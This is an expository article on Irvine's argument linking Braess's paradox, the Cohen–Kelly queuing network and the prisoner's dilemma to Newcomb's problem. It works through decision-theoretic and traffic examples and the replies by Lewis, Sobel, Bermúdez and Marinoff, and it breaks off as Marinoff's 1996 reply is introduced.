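# Irvine's argument that Braess's paradox solves Newcomb's problem

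## Newcomb's problem and Irvine's proposed solution

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of rational choice. A person must decide whether to take one box or two after a highly reliable predictor has acted on a forecast of that decision. Braess's paradox is the finding that adding a road to a congested network can lengthen every driver's journey. In 1993 the Canadian philosopher Andrew Irvine argued that the two have the same structure, and that Newcomb's problem is therefore no harder to solve than Braess's paradox. He connects them through the prisoner's dilemma, a better-known puzzle, and defends taking both boxes.

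William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, stated the problem in 1960 but never published it. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb invented it to test his own ideas and would have taken one box, since he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner then wrote about it in his *Scientific American* column and received a great many letters. Nozick read them and wrote a response, which Gardner published in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974.

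### The boxes and the two arguments

One box holds $1,000 in plain view. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before you choose, the predictor forecasts what you will do. It puts the million in the opaque box if it expects you to take only that box. It leaves the box empty if it expects you to take both or to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss. You know all this, and you know that the predictor has been right many times before, about you and about other people facing the same boxes.

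| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so the million is either there or not, and in each case taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Two-boxing is therefore a dominant option, meaning one that is better than every alternative whatever the other players do or the world is like. Nozick illustrates the argument by imagining that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that someone has been looking into it for a week. That person knows whether the million is there, and nothing you do now will change what they see.

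The argument for one box starts from the predictor's record. Suppose that it is right 99% of the time, whichever choice a person makes. Then the expected values, given each choice, are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor does not have to be nearly this accurate. If it is right with probability *p*, one-boxing has the higher expectation whenever *p* exceeds one half plus the ratio of the small prize to twice the large one. With Newcomb's amounts, the threshold is 0.5005, as many of Gardner's correspondents worked out for themselves. A smaller prize in the opaque box raises it slightly. *Newcomb's Paradox* (Johnson 2025), a set of lecture slides, puts only €10,000 in the opaque box and €1,000 in the other, which makes the threshold 0.55. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers still average €9,900 and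 two-boxers €1,100.

Nozick argued that different attitudes to money can't be what divides the two camps, because people who disagree about the boxes need not disagree about any ordinary gamble. He was replying to William Riker, a political scientist who had suggested to Gardner that the camps value money differently. People who accept the dominance argument expect the predictor to foresee their choice, so they expect to leave with $1,000, but they still think that taking both boxes is right.

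A more serious worry about dominance is that it depends on how the possibilities are divided. The table above has one column for a full box and one for an empty box. If the columns are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0. Neither choice is then better in both columns. Many letter writers concluded that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act. Since a full box is much more likely given one-boxing than two-boxing, they set the dominance argument aside.

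Nozick had considered this rule in his original essay and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene that causes it also inclines people towards a scholarly life. T did not have the gene. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and hence that he will die young. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball to improve his chances. The man's choice of career is evidence of who his father is but has no effect on it. Nozick concluded that a dominance argument fails only when the act affects which state obtains, not when it merely changes our estimate of the state.

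Nozick warned that a clear case does not settle an unclear one merely by resembling it, since whatever makes the unclear case hard might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who offers such a parallel has to explain why one case is clearer than the other. In his reply in Gardner's column, Nozick placed the same burden on one-boxers who declared the problem equivalent to one in which the human moves first, in the open. The warning also applies to Irvine, whose whole case is a parallel between Newcomb's problem and Braess's paradox.

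### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have since built the two arguments into general theories. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on the act:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

Here *a* is an act, *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, u(a, s) is the value of doing *a* in state *s*, and P(s | a) is the probability of *s* given that one does *a*. In the chapter *Decision*, Richard Jeffrey traces this account of preference as conditional expected utility to his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. He also admits that Newcomb problems look like a difficulty for it, because the acts in them are mere symptoms of conditions that one would bring about or prevent if one could.

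Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. If the states are all of that kind, the formula becomes:

U(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

The only change is that P(s) has replaced P(s | a), but in Newcomb's problem that is enough to reverse the ranking. Let *q* be the probability that the million is in the box. Since the choice cannot affect the contents, the same *q* goes into both calculations:

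- One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher for every value of *q*. An evidential theorist, however, uses 0.99 as the probability of a full box when evaluating one-boxing and 0.01 when evaluating two-boxing. This difference of 0.98 gives one-boxing the higher expected payoff despite the extra $1,000 from two-boxing.

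The disagreement is narrower than the totals suggest. Take someone who is certain that they will two-box and who trusts the 99% predictor. For that person *q* is 0.01, so two-boxing is worth $11,000 on both the causal and the evidential formula. The formulas differ on the value of one-boxing, which would have been worth $990,000 to this person on the evidential formula but only $10,000 on the causal one, because the box is probably empty whatever they do. The theories therefore disagree about whether other one-boxers' winnings are evidence of what this person would have won by one-boxing.

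The economist William Bamberger made nearly the same point in a letter to Gardner. He argued that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when the question is what a single person would get from each option. This describes the disagreement fairly but does not quite resolve it because, as Nozick observed, one still has to say which probabilities that person ought to use.

Causal decision theory is the usual basis for two-boxing, but many philosophers have resisted it. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) lists proponents of one-boxing from Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit in 1972 to Huw Price and Wolfgang Spohn forty years later.

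### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Irvine starts from game theory rather than from either of these theories. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and Irvine begins in particular with the fact that sensible choices by each person can leave everyone worse off. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each must either stay silent or confess. The table gives the resulting prison sentences in years.

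| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 10, B: 0 |
| A confesses | A: 0, B: 10 | A: 5, B: 5 |

A does better by confessing whether B stays silent (no time in prison instead of one year) or confesses (five years instead of ten). Confessing is therefore A's dominant option, and B's by the same reasoning. Both confess and serve five years each, though they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

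Two confessions form a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. No other combination in the table is an equilibrium. If both suspects stay silent, either could serve one year less by confessing. If only one confesses, the other could cut their sentence from ten years to five by confessing too.

An outcome is Pareto-inefficient when another possible outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Mutual confession is inefficient because both suspects would prefer mutual silence. The outcomes in which only one suspect confesses are efficient, because any change that helps the suspect serving ten years sends the other to prison. The game's only equilibrium is thus also its only inefficient outcome. This is not a contradiction, because an equilibrium only rules out gains that a player could make by acting alone, and here the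 suspects would both have to act differently to reach the outcome they prefer.

The pattern can also involve more than two players. *Cigarettes, hard labour and a box full of money*, an essay on this family of puzzles, finds it in paying taxes, voting and avoiding nuclear war, where a person who defaults tends to gain but everyone loses if all default. The essay also connects the pattern to Newcomb's problem. People who reason alike may well choose alike, so my choice can be evidence of yours even when neither of us influences the other.

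### Irvine's paper

Irvine presented early versions of his paper at a philosophy of science conference in Dubrovnik in April 1992 and at the University of Victoria in March 1993. "How Braess' Paradox Solves Newcomb's Problem" appeared in *International Studies in the Philosophy of Science* in 1993 (Irvine, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025). Peter Danielson included it in his 1998 collection *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution*.

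Irvine's paper begins by observing that people regularly describe Newcomb's problem as a clash between equally defensible but contradictory models of rationality, while they describe Braess's paradox as merely a surprising equilibrium in a physical network. Nobody thinks slow traffic reveals a contradiction in the idea of a rational driver. Irvine argues that it is a mistake to treat the two differently, because they are structurally identical. He considers both to be instances of the well-known game theory result that equilibria of non-cooperative games, in which players cannot make binding agreements, are generally Pareto-inefficient.

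Irvine treats Newcomb's problem and Braess's paradox as different limiting cases of the general result. In Newcomb's problem, there is only one player. In Braess's paradox, the "players" need not be separate individuals, and the paradox can arise in physical systems as well as among drivers. If this is right, whatever explains Braess's paradox, the easier puzzle, should also explain Newcomb's problem.

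To get from roads to boxes, Irvine builds a chain with two intermediate cases:

1. He couples Braess's paradox to the Cohen–Kelly network, a 1990 queuing version by Joel Cohen and Frank Kelly in which an added link raises everyone's mean transit time.
2. He couples the Cohen–Kelly network to the prisoner's dilemma.
3. He couples the prisoner's dilemma to Newcomb's problem, a connection that Steven Brams had drawn in 1975 and David Lewis in 1979.

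According to Johnson's outline of the paper, Irvine uses a version of Braess's paradox made of strings and springs, and he extends the prisoner's dilemma from two players to any number through free-riding, where people enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it. The claim of identity matters at each step because if A has the same structure as B, and B the same structure as C, then A and C also share it, which mere resemblance would not guarantee. Louis Marinoff, whom Irvine thanks for detailed suggestions on the paper, later replied that the links are only similarities, and Anthem Press describes a book by Marinoff that again rejects Irvine's conclusion.

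Irvine is a two-boxer. His curriculum vitae links that position to his denial that past observed frequency is an infallible guide to probability, which is a different reason from the causal theorist's.

Irvine's position is more common among specialists than among the public. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both; most of the rest thought the problem's conditions impossible or inconsistent. A 2016 *Guardian* poll, which Johnson also cites, drew 31,854 votes, with 53.5% for one box and 46.5% for both.

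Philosophers lean the other way, though without a majority. The most recent large survey, described in Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports 39% for two-boxing, 31% for one-boxing and 31% for other answers, with some respondents endorsing more than one answer. These percentages cover the 1,071 people who answered the question; the rest skipped it or did not know the problem well enough. According to the forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

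## Networks in which an added route slows everyone

Irvine's argument starts with road networks. Dietrich Braess, a German mathematician, published the original example of the paradox in 1968. According to Nagurney and Boyce's *Preface to “On a Paradox of Traffic Planning”* (2005), he wanted to distinguish the traffic pattern that is best for all vehicles together from the one that results when each driver looks for the fastest route. The two patterns coincide on uncongested roads, because no driver delays another. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, the English translation of Braess's paper, shows by example that they can differ when roads are congested.

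### Braess's six travellers

Six travellers are going from the same start to the same finish, and they can take a northern or a southern route. Each route has a narrow link, which takes 10f minutes when f people use it, and a wide link, which takes f + 50 minutes. The narrow link comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. (Braess's formulas give costs, which he identified with travel time. Minutes are just a convenient unit.)

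If three people take each route, the narrow links take 30 minutes and the wide links 53, so every journey takes 83 minutes. Anyone who switched would be the fourth person on the other route and would need 40 + 54 = 94 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

A new link now opens from the midpoint of the northern route to the midpoint of the southern one, and it takes f + 10 minutes. Travellers can use it to take both narrow links and avoid both wide ones. The first northern traveller to try this crossing route needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, a saving of two. But this traveller adds to the traffic on the southern narrow link, so the three people on the southern route need 93 minutes instead of 83. One of them can reduce this to 92 by switching to the crossing route, and then everyone needs 92 minutes.

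| Travellers on the northern, southern and crossing routes | Northern time | Southern time | Crossing time | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | 83 | 83 | – | 498 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 82 | 93 | 81 | 524 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 552 |

The last row is an equilibrium. A traveller who switched from either old route to any other route would need 103 minutes, and one who switched from the crossing route to an old one would need 93. All six would be better off if they ignored the new link, but then any one of them could save two minutes by using it.

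*The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) analyses the same network but puts the time on the empty crossing route at 70 minutes, not 81, because it treats traffic as a continuous flow in which one more driver does not measurably change the travel time on any link. Transport researchers call the equilibrium of such a flow a Wardrop equilibrium. Kameda's *Models of Paradoxical Coincident Cost Degradation in Noncooperative Networks* describes it as a Nash equilibrium with infinitesimal players. Both treatments end at 92 minutes, which supports Irvine's remark that the "players" in Braess's paradox need not be separate individuals.

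The new link does harm only at some levels of traffic. Two travellers would both take the crossing route and arrive in 52 minutes, instead of the 61 it would take without the link. With ten travellers, the narrow links are so slow that nobody takes both, so the new link stays empty. Nagurney and Nagurney cite a result by Pas and Principio that, for these link times, the paradox occurs only when demand is between 2.58 and 8.89.

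### Four thousand drivers

Tittel's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* uses a version with simpler link times, in which 4,000 drivers again have two routes. On each route, one link takes a hundredth of a minute for each driver on it, and the other always takes 45 minutes. With 2,000 drivers on each route, every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

A connecting road then opens that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it finishes the trip in about 40 minutes. Once all 4,000 drivers use it, each needs 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who goes back to one of the old routes needs 85.

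Everyone ends up on the new road because a congestible link takes only 40 minutes even with every driver on it, which is still better than 45. Using both congestible links is therefore dominant. In Braess's own network, the crossing route is not dominant, since it is a bad choice when enough other people take it. This difference matters for whether such networks are prisoner's dilemmas.

A planner who could assign routes would still send some drivers over the connecting road. If 500 drivers took it and 1,750 took each of the old routes, the trips would take 45 and 67.5 minutes respectively. The average would be 64.7 minutes, slightly better than the 65 minutes without the road, and every driver would arrive sooner than in the 80-minute equilibrium. In Braess's network, though, the best plan leaves the new link empty. An extra road can never make the best plan worse, because a planner who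 controls all the traffic can always close it.

There are some signs of the effect in real cities. Nagurney and Nagurney mention two closures after which traffic reportedly improved: 42nd Street in New York on Earth Day in 1990 and a main tunnel in Seoul in 1999. Such closures are weak evidence, though, since some people may have stayed at home.

### Springs and strings

The same reversal can happen in a system that makes no choices. Cohen and Horowitz (1991), in *Paradoxical behaviour of mechanical and electrical networks*, describe a weight that hangs from two identical springs, one above the other, with a short string linking them. Two longer safety strings hang slack, one running from the support to the top of the lower spring and the other from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. When someone cuts the linking string, the weight rises, although Cohen and Horowitz and the people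 they asked expected it to drop.

The idealised springs in the example have no length when unloaded and stretch by one metre per newton of force. The weight exerts 0.5 newtons, the linking string is 0.375 metres long and each safety string is 1 metre long.

- **Before the cut:** Each spring carries the whole weight and stretches by 0.5 metres. The weight hangs 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.375 metres below the support.
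- **After the cut:** The safety strings tighten, and the weight hangs from two parallel lines, each with one spring and one safety string. Each spring carries half the weight and stretches by only 0.25 metres. The weight hangs 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 metres below the support.

The weight therefore rises by 12.5 centimetres. Energy is conserved, because the energy stored in the springs falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 joules, and lifting the weight takes only 0.0625 joules. With these springs and this weight, cutting the linking string raises the weight if the string is between 0.25 and 0.75 metres long. The effect requires the fixed-length strings and could not happen in a network made only of such springs.

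The apparatus corresponds to a road network if force represents traffic and length represents travel time. The springs are then roads that slow as traffic increases, the safety strings are roads with a fixed travel time, and the linking string is the connecting road. Cohen and Horowitz call such translations exact because traffic into a junction equals traffic out, just as the upward and downward forces on a knot are equal, and because all the paths in use between two points must have the same travel time in the road network, just as they must have the same length in the apparatus.

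The spring model can be checked against the 4,000-driver network. In this version, one metre stands for 45 minutes, the weight exerts 8/9 of a newton, and the springs are tied directly together because the connecting road takes no time. The weight hangs at 1.78 metres, or at 1.44 metres once the springs are separated. These lengths convert to 80 and 65 minutes, the travel times with and without the connecting road.

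The apparatus helps Irvine argue that nothing is wrong with our idea of rationality. Springs do not reason, so if they show the same reversal as traffic, the reversal need not come from a defect in how drivers think. It is less clear how much this helps with Newcomb's problem, which is about what someone ought to do. The balance of forces determines where a weight will hang, but the question of what is rational does not arise for a weight. The same equations describe the springs and the drivers, but Irvine still has to show that a person in front of two boxes is in a situation with that structure, and that the structure settles which choice is rational.

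### The Cohen–Kelly network

Irvine's next case is a network of queues rather than roads. In *A paradox of congestion in a queuing network*, Cohen and Kelly (1990) point out that self-interested users cannot refrain from using the added capacity, even though it slows them all. Their network has the same layout as Braess's roads, but Marinoff denies that the two are similar enough to support Irvine's argument.

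A queue with a single server, like a shop with one till, replaces each congestible link. Customers arrive at random, so the time each spends there varies. If the server can handle φ customers per unit of time and f arrive, the mean time in the queue, including service, is 1/(φ − f). Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Braess paradox* gives the same formula for a standard single-server queue. Unlike the time on Braess's narrow links, this time grows without limit as f approaches φ.

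Kameda describes the two original routes as each having one queue and one fixed delay of 2, in opposite orders. Each route carries traffic λ, so the mean transit time is 2 + 1/(φ − λ). The added link goes from the end of the first route's queue to the start of the second route's queue and has a fixed delay of 1.

The new equilibrium follows from the choice that customers face when they leave the first queue. They can accept the fixed delay of 2, or they can take the added link, with its delay of 1, and then join the second queue. The added link is faster as long as the second queue takes less than 1. Customers therefore keep choosing it until that queue takes exactly 1, at which point the two options are equal. The same reasoning applies at the start of the journey, where customers choose between a fixed delay of 2 and the first queue followed by the added link. So in equilibrium:

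- Each queue takes 1, which means that 1/(φ − f) = 1 and the traffic through it is f = φ − 1.
- Each original route takes 1 + 2 = 3.
- The route over the added link takes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

This requires some traffic on all three routes. Total traffic is 2λ, and the two queues together serve 2(φ − 1). Customers on the added link pass through both queues and everyone else through only one, so the added link carries 2(φ − 1) − 2λ, or 2(φ − 1 − λ). That leaves 2λ − (φ − 1) on each original route. Both quantities are positive when 2λ > φ − 1 > λ, the condition Kameda states. This condition also guarantees that the added link makes the journey slower, because φ − λ > 1 means that each queue originally took less than 1 and the whole journey less than 3.

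With φ = 2.5 and λ = 1, each queue takes 1/1.5 = 0.67 before the link opens, and each journey takes 2.67. A customer who tried the empty link would need only 0.67 + 1 + 0.67 = 2.33. In the new equilibrium, half of the customers use the link, each queue serves 1.5 customers per unit time instead of 1, and everyone's mean transit time rises by 12.5% to 3. With φ = 101 and λ = 60, the mean time rises from 2.02 to 3, an increase of about 48%, which is close to the 50% limit that Kameda gives for this network.

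### Why nothing is contradictory

Solving Braess's paradox means explaining how each of the six travellers can be choosing well while all of them are worse off than before, not finding a way to get them back to 83 minutes. As with the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium need not be the best arrangement, because it means only that no one can gain by changing their choice alone. Both travellers on the crossing route would have to leave it to bring everyone back to 83 minutes.

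A new option can make people worse off when others get it too. This is surprising because it seems obvious that having more options can't hurt. That is true for someone whose surroundings stay the same, since that person can ignore the new option. But a northern traveller who starts using the crossing route saves two minutes and delays each of the three southern travellers by ten minutes, which the northern traveller doesn't take into account.

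The travellers' separate choices minimise a quantity other than total travel time. Braess proved that, under fairly general conditions, the equilibrium of a traffic flow is the solution to a minimisation problem, as Nagurney and Boyce explain. For six travellers, the quantity is found by adding up the time each link would take with one user, with two, and so on up to the actual number, and then adding the results for all the links. A narrow link with three users contributes 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. The sum for the whole network is 432 when three people take each of the old routes. It falls to 430 when the first traveller crosses over and to 429 when the second does, so each switch reduces it by exactly the time that the switcher saves. Total travel time meanwhile rises from 498 minutes to 552. Similarly, the springs settle where potential energy is lowest, which need not be where the weight hangs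 lowest.

Cohen and Horowitz connect this to Pradeep Dubey's 1986 theorem, which Irvine relies on. Roughly, the theorem says that equilibria are usually inefficient in games whose payoffs vary smoothly with the players' choices. Braess's paradox is a striking case because the inefficiency appears when someone improves the network.

Different incentives would remove the problem, but better reasoning by the drivers would not, at least if each driver's choice is independent of the others'. Nagurney and Nagurney calculate tolls that would remove it in Braess's network: 30 on each narrow link, 3 on each wide link and nothing on the new one. The tolls total 60 on the crossing route and 33 on each of the old routes. Drivers who still consider only their own time and tolls then divide evenly between the old routes, and each journey takes 83 minutes again.

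## The prisoner's dilemma as the link, and Marinoff's reply

Two steps in Irvine's argument use the prisoner's dilemma. One links the Cohen–Kelly network to a many-player dilemma, and the other links the two-player dilemma to Newcomb's problem.

### Free riding

Free riding is a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten neighbours can each pay $5 towards street lighting, and each payment is worth $1 to each of the ten. Paying leaves a neighbour $4 worse off than not paying, whatever the others do, so refusing is the dominant option. But each neighbour gains $5 if all ten pay, and nothing if nobody does.

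Pettit writes in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* that the question of whether self-interested people would cooperate has been near the centre of social theory since at least Hobbes. Irvine cites another article by Pettit, from 1986, which distinguishes free riding from "foul dealing". A free rider benefits from what others contribute, while a foul dealer gains by hurting them. If one neighbour refuses to pay, the other nine still gain $4 each, more than if nobody had paid. In the two-player dilemma, a lone confession sends the other suspect to prison for ten years, twice as long as if both had confessed. The same kind of harm occurs in every two-player dilemma, because the player who cooperates alone always gets the worst outcome.

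The 4,000 drivers are more like the neighbours. The first driver to use the connecting road adds a hundredth of a minute to the trips of half the others, who remain far better off than if everyone used it. So when Irvine moves from many players to two, he also moves from free riding to foul dealing. This doesn't change which option is dominant, but it makes "structurally identical" a strong description.

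### Is the new route a dominant option?

A network is a many-player prisoner's dilemma only if the new route is better for each driver whatever the others do. Third Bit's *Braess's Paradox* (2026) describes a network that sounds like a dilemma, since all the drivers take the new road and their individually rational decisions leave everyone worse off. The forum post *Does Braess's paradox show up in markets* more cautiously suggests that the network would be a dilemma "for some settings of the numbers".

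A little algebra shows which settings these are. Suppose that there are N drivers, that a congestible link takes α minutes for each driver on it, that a fixed link takes c minutes, and that the connecting road takes no time. A driver who uses the connecting road swaps a fixed link for a congestible one, which takes at most Nα minutes. The new route is therefore dominant if Nα < c. Everyone then takes it and needs 2Nα minutes, compared with Nα/2 + c before, so everyone loses if c < 1.5Nα. The network is a dilemma when both conditions hold:

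Nα < c < 1.5Nα

With 4,000 drivers the numbers are 40 < 45 < 60, so this version passes the test. With 5,000 drivers on the same roads, it fails. If all of them took the new route, each would need 100 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would need only 95. At equilibrium some drivers stay on the old routes and every trip takes 90 minutes, up from 70 before the road opened. Braess's paradox still occurs, and is worse than with 4,000 drivers, but no driver has a dominant option. On these roads the paradox occurs with 3,000 to 9,000 drivers, but the dilemma occurs only with 3,000 to 4,500.

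Braess's own example also fails, because the crossing route is not dominant with six travellers. If all six took it, each would need 60 + 16 + 60 = 136 minutes, and one who left it would need 60 + 51 = 111. With only three travellers, the crossing route is dominant, because the new link and the second narrow link together take at most 13 + 30 = 43 minutes, while the wide link they replace takes at least 51. All three travellers then cross and need 73 minutes each. Without the new link, two of them would have needed 72 minutes and the third 61.

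In the Cohen–Kelly network, the added link is worth taking only while the mean time in the queue it leads to is below 1. In the earlier example, each queue can serve 2.5 customers per unit of time and each original route carries traffic of 1. If everyone used the link, each queue would take 2 and the whole journey 5, while a customer who switched to an original route would take only 4. The link is never dominant under Kameda's condition, which keeps some customers on each original route. But faster servers can make it dominant. If each queue can serve 3.25 customers per unit of time, the mean time in each is at most 0.8, so the link is always worth taking, but adding it raises the mean transit time from 2.44 to 2.6.

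| Network | New route is dominant, and everyone loses | Everyone loses, but the new route is not dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Roads with fixed 45-minute links | 4,000 drivers: 65 minutes rises to 80 | 5,000 drivers: 70 minutes rises to 90 |
| Braess's roads | 3 travellers: 72, 72 and 61 minutes rise to 73 | 6 travellers: 83 minutes rises to 92 |
| Cohen–Kelly queues, with traffic of 1 on each original route | Service rate of 3.25: 2.44 rises to 2.6 | Service rate of 2.5: 2.67 rises to 3 |

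Whether a network is a prisoner's dilemma thus depends on how heavy the traffic is relative to its capacity, not on its layout. Irvine's first link therefore holds for some traffic levels and capacities, but not for Braess's paradox in general.

Irvine could instead appeal to the broader principle that equilibria are usually inefficient, of which Cohen and Kelly present their network as apparently the first queuing example. This principle covers every case in the table, whether or not there is a dominant option, but it provides a weaker link than Irvine needs. The case for two-boxing is that it pays more whatever the predictor has done. That argument doesn't carry over to Braess's six travellers, because the right choice for each depends on what the other five are doing. The principle also fits the prisoners less well than the customers, since it concerns games with smooth payoffs, and a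 suspect who must either confess or stay silent cannot adjust his choice smoothly.

### From two prisoners to two boxes

David Lewis's 1979 article, "Prisoner's Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem", argues for the second link by restating the dilemma with the sums from Newcomb's problem. Two prisoners are in separate rooms, and each may take or leave $1,000. Each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. If both leave it, each gets $1,000,000. If both take it, each gets $1,000. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

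Taking the thousand is dominant, but both prisoners do worse if they both take it than if neither does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are also the same as in Newcomb's problem, but here my million depends on what the other prisoner does, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on a prediction of what I will do.

Lewis argued that this difference is superficial. He thought nobody has to predict my choice in advance, as long as the million depends on some process whose result is good evidence of what I choose. The process could even take place after I choose. One way to forecast my choice would be to put a copy of me in the same situation and see what the copy does. Another person who thinks as I do is a rougher copy. If the prisoners are enough alike, each one serves as the other's predictor, and the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Lewis thought that both prisoners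 should take the thousand.

Steven Brams connected Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma in 1975. Marinoff's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains the connection through the order of moves. By the time Newcomb's player chooses, the being has already ruled out two of the four outcomes, though the player doesn't know which two. A prisoner may likewise suppose that the other has already spoken to the police. The prisoners cannot both have gone second, but each can suppose that he did without contradiction, because the order doesn't affect the sentences.

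Brams hoped that the connection would help to resolve the dilemma. Following a suggestion by John Ferejohn, he divided Newcomb's table by whether the predictor is right or wrong, so that neither choice is dominant, and then did the same for the prisoners. Suppose that the other prisoner will stay silent if they predict my silence and will confess if they predict my confession, and that they predict correctly with probability x. Then silence has the higher expected value when:

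x > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]

T is the payoff for confessing alone, R for mutual silence, P for mutual confession and S for staying silent alone. This rearranges an inequality in Marinoff's thesis. With the prison sentences used earlier, x must exceed 10/14, or about 0.71. With Lewis's monetary payoffs, it must exceed 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. These thresholds hold if each extra dollar or year of freedom is worth as much as the last. When Marinoff instead lets the value of money grow with its logarithm, the threshold in Newcomb's problem rises to two thirds.

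### How alike must the prisoners be?

Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that not every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The payoffs alone make a situation a prisoner's dilemma, but causal and evidential reasoning clash only if one prisoner's choice is also evidence of the other's. Two suspects who barely know each other may have no such evidence. Suppose I think the other suspect is 50% likely to confess, whatever I do. On both the causal and the evidential formula, I can then expect to serve five and a half years if I stay silent and two and a half if I confess, so confessing is better on both theories.

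Sobel's point limits Lewis's claim more than it refutes it, because Lewis also required the prisoners to be sufficiently alike. But it is hard to know when they are. Newcomb's player can look up the predictor's record, as Marinoff notes, while a prisoner facing a single dilemma has no such record and can only guess.

A predictor's good record can mislead if it measures how often each prediction was right rather than how often each choice was predicted. Marinoff discusses an example by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which a predictor has made about a million predictions and has been right 90% of the time, both when it predicted one box and when it predicted two. It predicted one box only 100 times, but 100,090 people took one box, and only 90 of them found the million. One-boxers therefore averaged about $899 and two-boxers about $1,011, so even an evidential decision theorist would take both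 boxes. Marinoff rejects the example on the ground that the chance of a prediction given a later choice reverses the order of events. This seems to be a mistake, because a later event can be good evidence of an earlier one, and evidential decision theory uses exactly this probability. The same problem can arise in the prisoner's dilemma. If almost everyone confesses, other people's choices are easy to predict, but a prisoner's silence may still be very weak evidence of what the accomplice will do.

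Being alike doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In an interview, *Deep Dives into Persistent Paradoxes* (Anthem Press, 2026), Marinoff describes computer tournaments of prisoner's dilemmas in which a strategy that maximised expected utility outperformed the other strategies. When it played against a copy of itself, though, each copy could wrongly classify the other as exploitable, and both ended up defecting.

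The assumption that people choose alike creates a further difficulty for Irvine, since he needs the drivers as well as the prisoners to be in a Newcomb problem. Suppose each of the 4,000 drivers is certain that all the others will choose as they do. If they all take the new route, each needs 80 minutes. If they all take the northern route or all take the southern route, they crowd its congestible link and each needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. An evidential theorist would therefore take the new route too, so the two theories don't conflict. To get back to about 65 minutes, each driver would have to toss a coin between the old routes, but in Newcomb's problem a coin toss leads to an empty box.

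José Luis Bermúdez attacked Lewis's argument from the opposite side in 2013, claiming that whatever makes the situation a Newcomb problem stops it from being a prisoner's dilemma. To treat the other prisoner as my predictor, I have to believe that we will very probably choose alike. But then, he argued, I no longer take seriously the outcomes in which only one of us takes the thousand. Without those outcomes I am not in a prisoner's dilemma, and I choose only between a million for each of us and a thousand for each of us.

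Mark Walker replied in 2014 that Bermúdez's reason was inadequate. Walker agreed with him, against Lewis, that the two problems differ, but located the difference elsewhere. Bermúdez answered in 2015 by contrasting strategic choice, in which each person must consider how the other will reason, with parametric choice, which is made against a fixed background. On this view, the prisoners face a strategic choice and Newcomb's player faces a parametric one.

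Bermúdez's original objection is strongest against perfect copies, for whom the mismatched outcomes are impossible. Lewis's prisoners can be much less alike. If they match only 60% of the time, the evidential formula gives $600,000 for leaving the thousand and $401,000 for taking it, while causal decision theory still recommends taking it. The mismatched outcomes happen 40% of the time, so they can't sensibly be ignored. Some prisoner's dilemmas therefore seem to be Newcomb problems, at least in that the two theories conflict over them. This is less than the identity Irvine claims, but it is enough reason to take the comparison seriously.

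### Marinoff's 1996 reply

Marinoff knew Irvine's argument well, since he had helped with the 1993 paper, which also cites his thesis. He replied in the same journal three years later with "How Braess' Paradox Solves Newcomb's Problem: Not!" He calls Irvine's paper engaging and ingenious but rejects every step of its argument.

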